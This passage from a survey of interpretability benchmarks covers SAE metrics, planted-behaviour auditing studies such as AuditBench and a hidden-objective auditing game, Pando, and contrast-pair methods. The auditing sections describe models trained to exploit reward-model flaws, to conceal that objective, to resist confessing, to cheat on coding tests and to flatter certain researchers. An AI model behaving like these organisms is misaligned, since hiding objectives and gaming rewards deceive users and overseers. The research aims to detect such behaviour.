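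The baselines can also learn a good deal. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still trained and can learn to detect when a concept is present. When each decoder direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, the decoder has more freedom than that limit suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of being within reach of any of these directions. But even if a true feature is perpendicular to a latent's starting direction, the latent can turn enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces this to 0.31. With that limit, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, which supports the conclusion that high scores do not require accurate directions.

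TopK's success on synthetic data did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real language models. A high score therefore doesn't show that the language model learned the features an SAE finds.

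### Checking the metrics against synthetic truth

If the usual scores are unreliable, researchers can use synthetic features to find out which ones to trust. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. It includes interpretability, causal editing, two versions of sparse probing, and two tests that ablate latents:

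- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise doctors from data in which all the doctors are men. The test ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

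Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task, for example, is to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1, which use the true features. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Metric | Latents used or ablated | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
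|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR tended to give better SAEs lower scores when 500 latents were ablated. At the usual setting of 10 ablated latents, SCR scores correlated positively with SAE quality, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs still outscored an artificial SAE that had the true directions and activated each latent at exactly the right times. At its usual setting, TPP was unrelated to MCC and ranked SAEs in almost the opposite order to F1.

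Two more tests on language models supported these results. In the first, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents ablated, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. SCR also fell at its usual setting for two of the four SAEs. In the second, Chanin scored one finished SAE five times with different random seeds. TPP's scores at its usual setting varied by 39% of their average, compared with under 1% for the more stable metrics. Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP, and considers a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets the most reliable metric. Even this version is poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

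However, the correlations depend on the synthetic features. On variants of SynthSAEBench with different activation rates or strengths, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin counts this against SCR, but the range for sparse probing on single features was equally wide on the same variants, from 0.00 to 1.00. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for a stable correlation. SCR's falling scores during training and its low score for the perfect SAE are stronger evidence against it.

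The metrics Chanin prefers also miss some flaws. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so each latent still activated at the same times but had another latent's direction.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
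| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, so shuffling the decoder didn't change them. SCR and TPP, the two metrics Chanin rejects, detected the damage. Sparse probing can correlate with MCC among ordinary SAEs, probably because those with better encoders tend to have better decoders too, but it can't detect a fault in the decoder alone. This also helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on causal editing.

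Conversely, a score based only on directions can't detect errors in when each latent is active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) shuffles the encoder, which changes when each latent is active but leaves every direction the same. MCC would not change, so a benchmark needs to check both directions and activations.

### The assumption that features are directions

All these synthetic tests assume that each feature is a single direction and that an activation is the sum of its active features. SAEs make the same assumption, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a best case. They argue that an SAE that fails even when the assumption is true is unlikely to work on a language model.

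This argument works only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap and correlate, so they had to guess these values. An SAE that fails because the features overlap too much, as may have happened in Korznikov and colleagues' 100-dimensional synthetic data, might do better on a real model.

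Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption about features. Their results show that SAEs would have problems even if the assumption were true, but they can't show that the assumption is true of language models, where both it and the SAEs could be at fault.

Some features may span more than one direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses activations that form a circle, which could be a single two-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a small space. An SAE can reconstruct the activations in either case, so a good reconstruction does not show which interpretation is right. Synthetic circles would allow a direct test, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such features to their benchmark, but they say it is hard to decide how to score an SAE on them.

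## Language models with planted behaviours

Synthetic activations come from a formula, so they can't show how well a method works on a whole language model. Other researchers train a full model to behave in a way they choose, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring one country's interests. They then test whether an auditor who doesn't know about the behaviour can find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

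Most of these tests compare *white-box* methods, which read or change a model's internals (such as its activations), with *black-box* methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

Builders usually start from a finished chat model and *fine-tune* it (train it further) on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B using two kinds of data. They gave the model the identity of PRISM-4, a fictional assistant.

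One kind of training data is demonstrations. A version of Claude acted out the behaviour in conversations, and Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 3,000 of the transcripts. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that Llama would otherwise behave normally.

The other kind consists of synthetic documents. For each behaviour, Claude wrote 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed PRISM-4 behaving that way. These documents describe the behaviour instead of demonstrating it, but Llama still adopted it when its instructions identified it as PRISM-4.

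After this training, models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%, according to a blog post about the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. To make the audits harder, the researchers trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions from a language model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote the confessions the attacker obtained as innocent answers. Half of the test models learned from the rewritten answers alone. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions through Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which cut the confession rates to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on demonstrations. The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two kinds of data and two ways of training against confession.

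Builders can plant a fact as well as a behaviour. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. The training data contains hints but never the word itself, so the model has to infer it. To check that the model had inferred the word, they asked it for hints about a word of its choice. It chose the secret word about as reliably as a model that had the word in its prompt.

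Planted behaviours provide weaker ground truth than compiled programs or InterpBench circuits. The builders know what they trained the model to do and can check that it does so, but don't know which components produce the behaviour. They can therefore grade an auditor's description of the behaviour, but not an explanation of how the model produces it.

The list of behaviours is also incomplete. Llama had quirks before the fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. An auditor who correctly reports one of these gets no credit.

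Knowing why a model behaves as it does is harder still. If training rewards a model for adding chocolate to recipes, the model may learn only to add chocolate, or it may learn to do whatever it expects to earn a reward. It will add chocolate to a lasagne recipe in both cases, so that behaviour doesn't show which of the two it learned.

### The blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set out to plant an objective in a language model, rather than just a set of habits. The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. A *reward model* is a network that scores answers in place of human judges, and developers often use one to train chat models.

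Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study that discovered these flaws. They then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of them. One of the 47 was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws exist, so the model also learned to keep its objective secret.

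The other five flaws served as a test. The model exploited them much more often after this training than before, which we would not expect if it had learned only 47 separate habits. It also exploited new flaws described in a news article in its prompt, and did so more often than when the article described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. This is good evidence that the model learned the objective, although all of it comes from behaviour.

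Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, in which one in every 10,000 pretraining documents was about the invented flaws. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The model had an odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit back to the flaws and list more than 90% of them.

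| Team | Access | How it found the planted documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find them | over 70 |

*Prefilling* means writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model continue. Team 3 began answers with what looked like private notes about what the model should not mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, so the team knew what to search for.

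The single researcher on team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active. One of them was most active on the planted documents. Marks and colleagues later found a planted document with much less effort by putting the same sentence into an ordinary search by meaning, using a small open-source model. The document ranked 20th. That search doesn't use the model under audit, so it can't reveal anything hidden in the model. The SAE feature may also have only matched the topic, so the result isn't a clear success for interpretability.

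SAEs did have an advantage when Marks and colleagues started from examples of the behaviour. A transcript of the model adding chocolate to a recipe activated a relevant feature, while a text search with such a transcript usually failed. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A blind team might not have chosen the same transcripts or noticed the feature.

The game is also weak evidence about the value of seeing a model's internals. Team 3 never used the weights in practice, so the main difference between it and team 4 was access to the training data. There were also only four teams, and they differed in size and experience. One of the two ways team 3 found the planted documents depended on an accident in how the data was made. The language models that wrote it kept reusing a few fictional names, so a search for "Carlos Mendoza" led from one planted document to another.

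The model also concealed its flaws imperfectly. Marks and colleagues had it continue plain text about an assistant with strange behaviours, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed important information about the flaws. When it wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% did. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, and both rates fell to nearly zero after they trained it against confession. An SAE trained on the original Llama still had a feature that was active both when the rebuilt model exploited various flaws and when it processed the planted documents. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, and no blind team has tested whether it would reveal the objective. How black-box methods compare with white-box ones therefore depends partly on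 how thoroughly the builders trained the model to conceal its behaviour.

### AuditBench

A human team can't replay a game because it already knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, the agent talked to one of the 56 models until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. Another language model checked whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

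Three of the black-box tools are prefilling, user sampling (the model writes the user's messages) and text completion (the model continues text without any chat format). Each has a *scaffolded* version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
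|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last row is a white-box tool that adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations. The other white-box tools were SAEs, the *logit lens* (which converts the activations of a middle layer into predicted words), *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and a second kind of steering. All of them did worse than the scaffolded black-box tools. Cywiński and colleagues found the same with their secret-keeping models. SAEs and the logit lens helped an auditor guess the secrets, but two black-box tools, prefilling and user sampling, helped more.

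The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers alone. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which is unsurprising because continuing plain text resembles their training. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that a method's score varies greatly with the model's training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that measures of a model's realism correlate with how easy it is to audit.

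### Good evidence that does not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by giving its output to a language model and asking it for ten guesses. They found that some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, a difference they call the *tool-to-agent gap* and attribute to several causes.

Plain text completion was a useful tool, but agents never used it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled agents. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agents wasted time investigating.

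Agents also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. One of its SAE features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

SAEs did sometimes help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this once in 16 attempts with ordinary chat, and eight times when it used SAE features about regulation and AI governance to guide its questions. It succeeded 14 or 15 times with activation oracles and with two of the scaffolded tools.

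The comparison between white-box and black-box tools is uneven. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools return a fixed set of results from the same 50 general prompts, while an agent with a scaffolded black-box tool can give it a hint and run up to 100 new prompts each time. This difference matters for behaviours that appear only in special circumstances. One model gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped to expose it, possibly because its activations on the 50 general prompts contain no sign of the behaviour. AuditBench therefore compares combinations of tools and prompts, and its results don't show whether a model's activations contain anything that its answers do not.

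### The elicitation confounder

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to answer that question. It starts from a problem called the *elicitation confounder*. If an auditor could have learned the behaviour just by asking the model, success with a white-box tool does not show that the tool found anything inside the model, because it may only have helped the auditor get at information that was already available. A fair test has to compare the tool with a black-box method that uses the same questions and answers.

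Zhong and colleagues also state this mathematically. Let *D* be a set of inputs with the model's answers, *V* any explanation the model gives, and *W* the output of a white-box tool. The auditor has to predict the model's yes-or-no answer *Y* to a new input *X*. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

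*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. If it is zero, the tool can't improve the best predictor.

The proof starts from the fact that the best guess is always the likelier answer. The accuracy of that guess is therefore one half plus the average distance between the probability of "yes" and one half. A tool can raise accuracy only by changing that probability, and the gain can't be larger than the average change. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in terms of the amount of information.

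For example, suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely given *D* and *V*, and that the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" to 70% or 30%, equally often. Accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. The tool has supplied about 0.082 nats of information (one bit is about 0.693 nats), so the bound allows a gain of up to 20.3 points, slightly more than the actual 20. But if the probability of "yes" was 90% and the tool moves it to 99% or 81%, accuracy does not change, even though the tool has supplied information, because the best guess is "yes" in both cases.

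The bound applies only to the best possible predictor. A real auditor can miss a pattern in the answers until a tool's output draws attention to it, so a tool can help even if it provides no new information. A tool can also make an auditor's performance worse.

### How Pando works

Each Pando model makes yes-or-no decisions in one of three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a policy. Every input has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, colour, price and horsepower. The planted rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. The simplest rules use only one, for example by answering "yes" for any used car and "no" for any new one.

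Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They used about 1,000 different wordings for the inputs, then tested the models on a new wording. They kept only models that were right more than 95% of the time.

They also controlled how the models explain their answers. One group learned to follow each answer with its true reason, such as yes because oversight is low and the risk is above 70. Another group learned to give a reason from a false rule that shares no fields with the real one. The last group was trained only on the answers. There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation, or 720 in total.

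The test has three steps:

1. The auditor gets ten random inputs with the model's answers, and the output of at most one tool for the same ten inputs.
2. GPT-5.1, the *rule extractor*, reads all of this and writes down the rule it thinks the model follows.
3. GPT-4.1, the *rule applier*, uses the written rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs.

The score is the share of predictions that match. Every tool uses the same inputs and instructions, so only the tool's output differs. The black-box alternative prefills the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue for ten tokens.

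### Which tools improved the predictions

The gradient methods measure how strongly each word in the input affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no". *RelP* (relevance patching) is a variant that changes the backward calculation through the network. *Circuit tracing* builds a graph of how features influence one another from the input to the answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent for each kind of explanation training.

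| Added to the ten examples | None | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models to explain themselves was the best method when they answered truthfully, at 81.8%, but it gave 73.1% when they answered falsely, slightly worse than having no explanation. When explanations were missing or false, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way, so the small differences between these three tools mean little.

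The gains depended on how much the examples revealed. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over the examples alone grew to about 10 points for models without true explanations. For rules with one field, almost every method was more than 92% accurate, so a tool could add little. Rules with four fields have 16 branches, which ten examples can't cover, and every method scored between 57% and 61% on them.

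Accuracy understates what the gradient methods found, because a correct prediction needs the right thresholds as well as the right fields. Zhong and colleagues therefore used F1 to score whether the written rule named the right fields. For models with no explanation training, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. The gain grew from 6.1 points for rules with one field to 22.7 points for rules with four, even though RelP hardly improved accuracy on four-field rules.

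The gains in accuracy look less impressive against another baseline, a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. It uses no language model, explanation or access to the model's internals, though it benefits from the correct assumption that the rule is a tree. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, where RelP scored 78.7%. GPT-5.1 had therefore not used all the information in the examples, and part of a tool's benefit could come from making up for that. The F1 scores are better evidence that RelP supplied something new, because the voting program's F1 on models without explanations was only 68.0%, about 10 points below RelP's.

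Pando also does not directly measure the gain in Zhong and colleagues' formula, which is what a tool adds for someone who already has the model's explanation. In the main comparison, each auditor gets either the explanation or a tool, not both. The result for truthful models shows that asking the model for an explanation works at least as well as examining its internals, but not whether doing both would work better.

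### Why most of the tools failed

To find out why most tools didn't help, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores each tool gave to the five fields with only two possible values, across 80 car-buying models. They calculated how much of the variation in a tool's scores came from which field was being scored, from the field's value, and from whether the planted rule used that field.

Suppose a tool always gives the brand a 9 and the colour a 1, whatever rule the model follows. Its scores then vary only by field, so they are useless for finding the rule. A useful tool would give high scores to the fields the rule uses and low scores to the rest.

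| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Most active SAE features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Whether the rule used the field explained more than half of the variation in RelP's scores, but almost none of the variation in scores for the logit lens and SAEs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the logit lens and SAEs mostly pick up what the input is about, while the gradient methods track how the model decides.

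For example, the SAE output for a used BMW included features for car brands, vehicle safety and the condition of an item. The model's rule depended only on whether the car was used, but the condition feature would probably have been active even if the rule had ignored condition, because the input mentions it. In the version that favours rare features, an average of 123 feature descriptions mentioned condition when the rule used it and 110 when it did not. None mentioned colour, whether or not the rule used it.

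The test disadvantages SAEs relative to gradients, though. An SAE's score for a field depends on whether the written descriptions of the active features mention that field. The descriptions of features chosen by gradient averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 mentions per field, so these scores could not have identified the rule whatever the features were doing. The SAEs also came from the original Gemma model, and fine-tuning may have created directions that they don't include. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the fine-tuning to keep the model closer to the original, but this did not help the SAEs. They did not train new SAEs on the fine-tuned models.

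Better use of the tools' output brought only small gains. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 versions of the auditor. The first version combined gradients with the model's own explanation. On the two scenarios the agent had not worked on, the best version scored 80.6%, compared with 79.2% for RelP. The agent also tried SAE features, attention weights and the logit lens, but discarded all three.

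Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. But the setting's simplicity particularly suits gradients. The rule depends on a few named fields, each a separate piece of the input, so an auditor only has to add up the scores of the words in each field. A hidden loyalty or a dislike of regulation has no such field, and in AuditBench, SAE features did help an agent to find the dislike of regulation. Success on such planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted, either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs, activation oracles and a third tool for reading activations did not help to predict unplanted behaviours.

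## Valid and invalid contrasts

Evidence about a variable's effect comes from comparing cases in which the variable differs. If a Pando auditor's ten examples are all used cars, for instance, the auditor can't tell from the model's answers whether it treats new cars differently.

People also explain a choice by comparing what happened with what could have happened instead. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, calls these the *fact* and the *foil*. The foil determines which explanation is correct. Suppose a model completes "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The part of the network that tracks who is giving the drink explains why it chose "Mary" rather than "John". The part that predicts a name explains why it chose "Mary" rather than "the". A method that finds only the first part leaves the second choice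 unexplained.

A benchmark supplies the comparison as a contrast pair. The pair is valid if the variable being studied changes, affects the output, and can be distinguished from anything else that changes with it.

### Swapping the carry

Mueller and colleagues test whether methods can find where a language model stores the carry when it adds two-digit numbers. Their causal model adds the ones digits, sets the carry to 1 if the total reaches ten, and adds the carry to the tens digits.

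In one example, the base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47. The base has a carry of 1, because 7 + 5 = 12, and the counterfactual has a carry of 0. If only the carry changed, the base answer would still end in 2 but its tens digit would fall from 4 to 3, giving 32 instead of 42. A method identifies directions in the activations that might hold the carry. An interchange intervention then copies the values along those directions from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If the network outputs 32, that supports the hypothesis that those directions hold the carry.

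Other counterfactual inputs would be less informative. The table shows what the network would output with 17 + 25 as the base input if the proposed directions held nothing relevant, the carry, or the whole answer.

| Counterfactual input | Its carry | Correct result | Nothing relevant | Carry | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 + 46 | 1 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| 11 + 21 | 0 | 32 | 42 | 32 | 32 |
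| 30 + 47 | 0 | 32 | 42 | 32 | 77 |

The input 38 + 46 has the same carry as the base, so it can't locate the carry, because directions that do nothing also pass. It does expose a method that copies too much. The input 11 + 21 changes both the ones digits and the carry, but its whole answer is 32, which is also the result of changing only the carry in the base. Directions that hold the whole answer therefore pass as well. Only 30 + 47 distinguishes directions that hold the carry from those that do nothing and those that hold the whole answer. It also rules out directions that hold the sum of the ones digits, since changing that sum from 12 to 7 would give 37 instead of 32.

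Mueller and colleagues chose half of their pairs at random and built the other half to target the carry. Their example of a targeted pair is 17 + 75, which has a carry of 1, and 11 + 71, which has a carry of 0, so their description of these pairs as leaving the carry unchanged must be a slip. The tens digits stay the same, which limits side effects. However, this pair has the same weakness as 11 + 21. Changing only the carry turns 92 into 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so detecting a method that copies the whole answer depends on the random pairs.

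Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test. Mueller and colleagues suppose that a model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. For example, the base question might label its options A to D, with the fourth, D, being right, while the counterfactual labels them Q, R, S and T, with the second, R, being right. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should give B, swapping in its letter should give R, and a swap that has no effect should leave D.

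Distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions to pass the swap test, was the most successful method on these questions. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 91% of the time for the position and 100% for the letter. For the carry, its best results were 65% on Llama and 35% on Gemma 2. A swap that did nothing would be right on about a quarter of the carry pairs, because in half of the random pairs both inputs have the same carry. In a later competition, a new variant of the method also reached 65% on Llama (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

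As Mueller and colleagues point out, a low score on the carry may mean that the models store the carry in a form that directions can't capture, or that they add without using a carry at all. In the second case, even a valid pair tests for a variable that the models don't use.

### Pairs generated from a causal graph

It is hard to change only one thing in a text. If an editor lowers the age in a job application from 55 to 25 and changes nothing else, the application may describe a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating every text from a known causal graph, which specifies how each concept depends on others.

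Each concept's value comes from a formula that combines the concepts influencing it with random noise. A simplified formula might set years of experience to age minus 22 plus noise, so a 40-year-old with 15 years of experience has a noise value of −3. GPT-4o turns all the values into a text, following a *template* (a narrative structure, usually taken from a real text) and a *persona* (incidental details such as hobbies).

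To make the other half of the pair, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, template and persona, and set one concept to a new value. They recompute everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again. If they change the age to 50, the noise stays at −3, so the experience becomes 25 years. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next token, which prevents random word choices from adding further differences.

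The benchmark has three datasets, each with at least eight concepts and roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs. In the first, a model predicts the risk of violence at work from an interview with a nurse. In the second, it diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a forum post. In the third, it rates job applicants from their personal statements.

The correct answer is the measured change in the model's output. If the probability of "outstanding" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when the age changes, the effect on that rating is −0.2. The measured effect need not match the effect in the causal graph. In the nurse interviews, changing the age has an average effect of 1.15 on the true risk category, summed over all categories. The effect is 1.05 on the predictions of a small Qwen model trained on the task, but only 0.30 on those of GPT-4o, which had no such training. A correct explanation of GPT-4o has to give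 the small effect. Toker and colleagues suspect that safety training made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details, although changing race in these interviews affected GPT-4o more than any other model.

They compared eight explanation methods on five models. Most of the methods use *matching*. To estimate the effect of changing a concept's value in a text, they search existing texts for one that has the new value and is otherwise similar, then compare the model's outputs on the two texts. The table shows the average distance between each method's estimates and the measured effects, and how often the method correctly ordered the effects of two changes.

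| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a pretrained language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Having a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
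| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Effects assigned at random would be in the correct order about half the time, so the last two methods did no better than chance on that score. The erasure method ran only on the diagnosis dataset and on open models, so its figures are less comparable with the others. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, gives only one overall ranking of the concepts. Its ranking agreed with the true order 41% of the time, compared with 85% for the best matching method.

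On CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, editing the text with a language model worked better than matching. People wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals by editing existing reviews, and Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating such edits. LIBERTy may similarly favour matching because the candidate texts come from the same generator as the correct counterfactuals. The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on how the benchmark's builders produce the counterfactuals.

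LIBERTy's pairs are also valid only for certain questions. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can change these too, so the pair measures what would happen if the applicant had been a different gender. It can't show whether the model responds to the mention of gender itself, because testing that requires a pair in which education and experience stay the same.

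### Contrasts that should have no answer

Researchers can also use invalid contrasts deliberately, to find out whether a method reports an explanation where none exists.

| Condition | What a sound method returns | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is the same in both inputs | No effect of that variable | Any effect credited to it |
| Several variables change together | Their joint effect | A claim that one of them caused it |
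| The alternative is impossible | No answer | Any answer |
| The training labels were shuffled | A different explanation from the one for properly trained network | A nearly identical explanation |
| The network has random weights | No learned mechanism | A score as good as on the trained network |

When a model adds a pair of two-digit numbers, a carry of 2 is an impossible alternative. Two digits add up to at most 18, so we can't ask why the model carried 1 rather than 2. Someone could write an invented activation for a carry of 2 into the network, but the network's response wouldn't show how it adds actual inputs.

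### Shuffled labels and random weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests of this kind for heatmaps in 2018. In the random-weight test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, they measured the correlation between the new heatmap and the original. A high correlation is a false positive, because the heatmap has stayed the same even though the network has lost what it learned.

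Plain gradients passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, the heatmaps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers. When they included the sign, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

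For the shuffled-label test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned the training labels to images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess on new images. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients also preserved the digit's shape, because it multiplies gradients by pixel values and the background pixels have a value of zero.

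*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a heatmap of a trained network should highlight it, but a heatmap of a random network may also do so because nothing else is there. The study therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained networks and gave visibly different heatmaps for random ones. Guided backpropagation's failure in the original test may thus be due as much to the images as to the method.

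A method can also easily pass these tests for the wrong reason. One that returned random noise would pass both, because its heatmap would be different every time. A network trained on shuffled labels has still learned which label goes with each image, and an explanation could legitimately reflect that.

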